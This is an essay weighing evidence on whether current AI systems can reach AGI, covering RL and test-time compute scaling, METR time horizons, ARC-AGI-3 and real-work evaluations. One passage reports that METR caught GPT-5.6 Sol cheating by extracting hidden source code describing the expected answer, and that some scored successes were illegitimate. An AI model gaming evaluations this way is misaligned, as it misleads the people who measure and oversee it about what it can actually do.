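### A hundred attempts at one problem

Test-time compute can raise a score without any more training. The simplest way is to try again. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

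1 − 0.98ⁿ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. A model that almost always fails on a single attempt can therefore appear reliable when given a hundred times the compute.

But 100 attempts produce about two right answers and 98 wrong ones, and something has to tell them apart. A proof checker can do this perfectly. If a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, only 67% of the answers it accepts are right, because 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) is about 0.67. If it accepts 10% of the wrong ones, only 17% are right. More attempts don't improve these percentages. Without any checker, the model could choose its most common answer, but if one particular mistake turns up 5% of the time and the right answer 2%, more attempts only make the model more likely to choose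 the mistake.

The 2% may also be an average over different problems. A model that always solves 2 problems in 100 and never solves the other 98 has a 2% success rate, and retrying wouldn't help it.

Longer chains of thought use test-time compute differently from repeated attempts, because the model can build on its earlier steps and gives only one answer. But it is hard to tell from a score chart how much better they do. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord points out that repeated attempts also produce an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic compute axis, and that the middle of this curve looks straight, as o1's does. He guesses that o1 does better than repeated attempts, since otherwise it wouldn't have taken so long to develop, but he finds little support for this in OpenAI's published data.

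Repeated attempts with a perfect checker would do well by this measure. If all problems were equally hard, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take only about seven times as many attempts, compared with the hundredfold increase in o1's chart. Real tests mix easy and hard problems, so the same gain would take more attempts. Reasoning models have the advantage that they can improve without an outside checker.

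MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that longer thinking also brings diminishing gains, and that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens.

### What RL and longer thinking cost

Ord used o1's charts to compare RL compute with test-time compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so raising the AIME score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much test-time compute. A later OpenAI chart is roughly consistent with this, showing the score on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold from o1 to o3.

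*Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* also separates two effects of RL training. On hard mathematics problems, RL added 6 percentage points when the length of the chain of thought stayed the same. It also taught the model to make good use of chains up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points. So 82% of the gain came from longer chains, which make each use of the model much more expensive.

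According to Ord, RL has brought gains for little extra compute only because companies started out using almost none for it. The table shows how each tenfold increase in RL compute changes total training compute, with pretraining set to 1.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
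| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first increases in RL compute added little to the total compute used for training. Once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, which xAI suggested was already true of Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase in RL compute makes total training compute 5.5 times as large. Ord estimates that an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL compute, which no company could afford. He concluded in October 2025 that AI might have lost its ability "to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence", since longer thinking gives a model more time to work on a problem without making it more skilled.

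The figure of a million is the product of two rough estimates. One is that a hundredfold increase in pretraining has about the same effect as a thousandfold increase in test-time compute, and the other is the ratio Ord read from o1's charts. A modest error in the slope of the line behind either estimate would change the result by orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer thinking is often cheaper than more RL, at least for problems a model can already solve. But RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking. Epoch AI considers the evidence on RL limited, because it rests on a few points from charts without numbers, and because better algorithms can change how quickly models improve with more RL. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, for instance, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast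 as a common alternative, though at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost.

High running costs may not last either. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more than o4-mini's, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. But it warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle in practice.

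Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that an improvement should count as inference scaling only if it raises the cost of running AI relative to the cost of human labour. Running costs can also rise because AI is doing longer tasks, which take more computation just as they take a person more time. If one model does work for $1 that would cost $100 from a person, and its successor does work for $50 that would cost $5,000, the running cost has risen fiftyfold but AI is just as competitive as before. Redwood Research suspects that most of the recent progress has not raised the relative cost.

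The companies' own charts do suggest, as Ord observes, that RL needs far more than ten times the compute to replace each tenfold increase in thinking. The objections do more to weaken his conclusion that progress is running into a cost barrier, because developers can also improve their algorithms, make models cheaper to run, and train better base models.

### The same loss and very different abilities

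The clearest evidence that loss alone no longer tracks ability comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Lorica reports that they had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI gives slightly different scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, about 129 and 147. Either gap is about as large as the one on this index between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150), which came out more than a year apart.

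GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, another pair of OpenAI models, give a similar result. Their losses were close to each other and lower than those of GPT-4o and o3, but Epoch AI scores GPT-4.5 at 138 and GPT-5.5 at 159.

| | Higher loss | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained to reason | GPT-4o: 129 | GPT-4.5: 138 |
| Trained to reason | o3: 147 | GPT-5.5: 159 |

In each column, the reasoning model scores higher at about the same loss, by 18 points in one column and 21 in the other. In each row, the model with the lower loss scores 9 to 12 points higher. So pretraining still matters, but in these comparisons it contributed about half as much as everything that came after it. The comparison is rough because the scores are uncertain by a few points and GPT-5.5 benefited from a year of post-training improvements that o3 did not have, which may account for much of the difference between them.

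The result is consistent with the finding that models with the same loss have similar abilities, because that finding describes models before RL. But it means that even if the pretraining scaling law holds, it is no longer enough to forecast what the best models will be able to do. A forecaster also needs to know how much compute developers will use for RL and at test time, and how well they will use it.

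### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen faster since reasoning models arrived. Its trend line through the record-setting models that were not trained to reason, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year. Its line through the record-setting reasoning models, from September 2024 onwards, rises by 14 points a year.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated when the change happened by finding the single bend that best fitted the record scores from late 2021 to the end of 2025. The bend came in April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Growth probably sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.1.

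That bend came five months before the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and even the latest date in the estimated range for the bend, August 2024, is before that release. Epoch AI says the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models, which is fair, but something else may have started it. The analysis also didn't test whether progress had been speeding up gradually, without a bend.

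Ord warned that gains from RL would come to require much more compute, but progress on the index has not yet slowed. The record stood at 150 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and reached 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 ten months later, a rate of about 15 points a year. Companies might have found more efficient RL methods, spent more on running their models, or benefited from better pretraining, since OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly again in early 2026. The index doesn't show which of these happened or how much compute the gains took, so it would look the same if developers had to increase their compute much faster to keep gaining 15 points a year.

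## How general today's systems are

A high score on a combined index doesn't show that a system is general, because big gains in programming and mathematics can hide weakness elsewhere. The sufficiency claim depends on generality, so the most useful tests cover work that critics think present systems can't do.

If a current system does something that supposedly needs a new architecture, it refutes the claim that one is needed for that task. If it fails, a larger version might still succeed, so a failure counts heavily against the view that current architectures can reach AGI only if it persists as models improve. Secrecy makes both successes and failures harder to interpret. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that outsiders know little about how OpenAI's model works. If the model contains an undisclosed new component, its successes are weaker evidence for current architectures.

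### Research mathematics

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. Few people expected this so soon. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030.

Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has moved on to 50 research problems that nobody had solved. A purpose-built program can check any proposed solution. By September 2026, AI had solved six of them. That month, OpenAI said its best internal model had solved more than 100 open problems. Genewein and colleagues also cite a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

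Testing models on unsolved problems largely removes the worry about contamination, where a model has seen the test answers in training. A model may still have read useful related work, as any mathematician would have. Selection is a bigger concern, because failed attempts get little attention and a count of solved problems means little without the number tried. Epoch AI chose its 50 problems in advance, so the six solved are a fairer measure of how often AI succeeds, although that result predates those of October and November.

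These results are strong evidence for the sufficiency claim, because they show that systems like today's can produce original work at the level of leading experts, which many critics doubted. But mathematics suits these systems unusually well. The problem is fully stated, the relevant knowledge is mostly published, and software can often check whether an answer is correct. A system could therefore succeed in mathematics and still be unable to do less well-defined work, such as running a small office.

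### Measuring the length of a task

METR's time horizon, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), covers more ordinary work. The 50% time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes 50% of the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

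METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of a task.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and tokens.
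3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for 16 hours.

The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. According to 80,000 Hours, it has doubled every four months since 2024, and by September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours, beyond which METR's tasks could not measure them reliably. METR published a harder set in November, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on this set GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person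 about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

### Half the time and four times in five

At 80% success, the best models of September 2026 could do only tasks of two to three hours. The shape of METR's curve explains how this fits with a horizon of 16 hours at 50%. If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

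where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 16 hours, a success rate of 80% at three hours requires b to be about 0.83. The table gives the rates this implies for other lengths.

| Time a human expert needs | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |

The first row is only an extrapolation, since METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Still, an employer who needs 99% reliability and has nobody to check the work could delegate far less than the headline figure suggests.

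The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons isn't closing much. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calculates that the 80% horizon has been a quarter to a tenth as long as the 50% horizon across recent models. Both have grown at about the same rate, so the 80% horizon reaches the same lengths, only later. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every four months from three hours, it will pass a working month in about two years.

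Chance errors explain only part of the unreliability. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its horizon, which was about two and a quarter hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help on the tasks with mixed results but not on those it always failed, which seem to need something the model lacked.

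### How far to trust the horizon

METR's test set has few long tasks. In 2025, *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most that year. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could inflate its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

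Even so, the estimates remained very uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the figure literally but still concluded that she had been too cautious. In January she had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours, which is about the length of the working week reported in November.

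Cheating also distorts the scores. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent loop. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Metavert also reports that, in an earlier METR review of tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of runs scored as successes were illegitimate.

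None of these problems is large enough to explain a rise from minutes to many hours. The trend supports the sufficiency claim for software and related work, because longer tasks require an agent to plan, remember what it has tried and recover from mistakes. It doesn't show that agents can learn a job. METR makes its tasks self-contained to be fair to agents and to contractors who have never seen the project. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, not by someone who knows the project well.

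The trend may extend beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to fields such as computer use and self-driving, often with less reliable data. METR found exponential growth in these fields too, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Games without instructions

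François Chollet's ARC puzzles test a different ability, learning something new from little experience. ARC-AGI-3, the version launched in March 2026, puts an agent in an interactive environment without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to experiment, work out what its actions do, and remember this from one level to the next, so memorised facts should be of little use.

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the scaffolding, which benchmark designers often call a harness. With the organisers' standard harness, which lets a model choose what notes to keep, it scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's own harness, it scored 99.9%. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure.

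In an announcement that Marcus quotes, ARC Prize said that Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels, presumably with OpenAI's harness. It also said that Astra built the most precise symbolic model of new environments that ARC Prize had seen. In one game, for example, Astra kept compact notes on the positions and lengths of the moving parts and on what each control did.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats the 37-point gap as a reason to discount the result. This is too harsh when assessing the sufficiency claim, which has always included scaffolding. The 99.9% is good evidence that present models can learn unfamiliar rules if the harness would help as much on any other long task, but it is much less informative if OpenAI tuned the harness to this kind of game.

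Other developers have also made rapid progress. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Anyone can inspect how these winning systems work, which helps with the problem of secrecy. However, they are specialised contest entries, so they show what present methods can do on these puzzles but not that one system can do everything else as well.

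Overall, the ARC-AGI-3 result is evidence for sufficiency. Critics can no longer say that current systems are unable to work out the rules of a new environment. Marcus accepts that the result is impressive and is pleased that the model uses symbolic representations, but he doubts that the ability is robust and expects many problems in open-ended work. Games also differ from most jobs because every level has an end state that software can recognise.

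### Tasks from real workplaces

Evidence from real work is less encouraging. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it sets for its employees. This is one employer's judgement, but the tasks are unlikely to have appeared in training data and nobody had simplified them for a benchmark. The result shows that the best systems of late 2026 aren't yet AGI, but not whether their successors will fail in the same way.

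In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), looked at where the company's agents do well and badly. Udinmwen (2026) gives some of the figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs models.

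The two reports are compatible only if "including" in the September definition allows for many failures. An intern who finished fewer than half of all afternoon-long assignments unaided would need a lot of supervision. The programming result also counts against the idea that models are weak only where success is hard to check, since programming is the standard example of a skill whose results are easy to check.

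Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from this data that METR's horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. He extrapolates from capability scores to estimate a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. He finds that this is 133 times as long as the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI and 177 times as long as at Google, which implies real-task horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

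His comparison exaggerates the gap because it uses an extrapolated figure of 26.7 hours. The measured 80% horizon in September was about three hours, and real work is still far behind that, by a factor of about 15 at OpenAI and about 20 at Google.

Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed as requested, an objection that Naam also discusses. Suppose 15% of the tasks that employees hand to an agent are impossible or too vague. The agent must then succeed on 94% of the remaining tasks to succeed on 80% overall. On the curve fitted earlier, an agent with an 80% horizon of three hours reaches 94% only on tasks of about 34 minutes. Bad requests at this rate could therefore make the horizon appear about five times shorter, which would explain much of the gap but not all.

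A constant gap between software and another field would matter less than it seems to, because exponential growth would bring the lagging field to software's present horizon in a fixed time. The table shows how long that would take.

| How far the field lags | If its horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 13 months | 23 months |
| 15 times | 16 months | 27 months |
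| 100 times | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 times | 40 months | 70 months |

The forecast therefore depends much more on how fast agents improve at real work than on how good they are now. Naam reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply. If that continues, it will be serious evidence against the sufficiency claim. But four months is a short time, and OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. Harder tasks would hide some of the improvement.

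Other tests of office work are more favourable. 80,000 Hours reports rapid progress on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic knowledge work, although OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest that progress extends beyond mathematics and programming, but they provide little evidence of whether an employer could leave an agent to do a job unsupervised.

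### From checkable answers to judgement

The sufficiency claim also depends on whether skills that models learn from checkable tasks carry over to other work. In his interview with Patel, Dario Amodei was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and he attributed about half of his remaining doubt to this question. His examples of hard-to-check work were writing a novel, planning a mission to Mars and making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. If the forecast fails, he thinks it will be because models master everything that can be checked, but not enough of those skills carry over, though many do.

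Patel replied that the emphasis on checking suggests a lack of confidence in generalisation, since people get good at both checkable and uncheckable work. He also doubted that checkable skills would be enough even for software engineering, which includes writing about plans and goals. Amodei still expected models to handle programming from start to finish within one or two years.

In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. For example, a code change can pass every test and still be too poorly organised for the program's maintainers to accept. But 80,000 Hours reports that METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its set, which suggests that agents start from a lower level on these tasks but haven't hit a ceiling.

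The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models were worse than people at rating arguments.

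According to the same account, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. The accounts disagree about a borderline case, but they agree that models are still weaker than people at this work, and the scores quoted by Newsroom America show a clear improvement. This suggests that present systems lack some of the judgement they need but can acquire more. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects that trends in hard-to-check work will remain difficult to establish.

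80,000 Hours cites a March 2026 New York Times test in which most people preferred AI writing to that of well-known literary authors, including Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. The test shows that models can write prose that readers like, but not that they can plan a novel, which was Amodei's example.

Better results on hard-to-check tasks may come from training on those tasks rather than from transfer. As 80,000 Hours notes, judging a strategy is easier than inventing one, so a model can grade another model's attempts and provide a training signal. To isolate transfer, researchers could take two copies of a model, give only one extra RL on mathematics and programming, and have experts compare their work in unrelated fields without knowing which copy produced it. Comparing successive commercial models can't isolate transfer, because their pretraining, RL tasks and scaffolding all change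 at once.

### Learning after release

In October 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed current systems' inability to keep updating their parameters as one of their biggest weaknesses. Agents in use rely mostly on context and notes instead.

Notes work well in some long tasks. ARC-AGI-3's standard harness depends on them, and Astra could use its notes on earlier levels to solve later ones. But the difference between Astra's two scores doesn't measure the value of better memory, because the organisers' harness already included notes and the two set-ups may have differed in other ways.

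Computer games provide a longer test. Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed in 50 hours using only what was on the screen, which 80,000 Hours considers about human level. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 was still terrible at Pokémon. A player has to keep track of a goal for many hours and recover from bad decisions, so the improvement is evidence that better models with scaffolding can complete long tasks without a new way of learning. It is weaker evidence that they can learn from experience, because the model was probably trained on many of the online guides to the game.

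Systems in the ARC competition come closer to learning after training. Faisal attributes this year's gains partly to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to the puzzle it is solving. This shows that a system can change its approach in response to a few examples, but the adjustment may not last beyond that puzzle. An employee has to accumulate knowledge over months without losing earlier skills.

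None of these tests measures whether an agent does a job better in its sixth month than in its first. To find out, an employer could run two copies of the same agent for six months, let one keep its notes, wipe the other's every week, and have supervisors compare their work without knowing which copy produced it. If the copy that kept its notes improved about as much as a new employee does, notes and context would be enough for that job, as Amodei expects. If it soon stopped improving while human colleagues kept improving, and larger models with longer contexts did no better, critics such as Patel would have much stronger evidence that something is missing.
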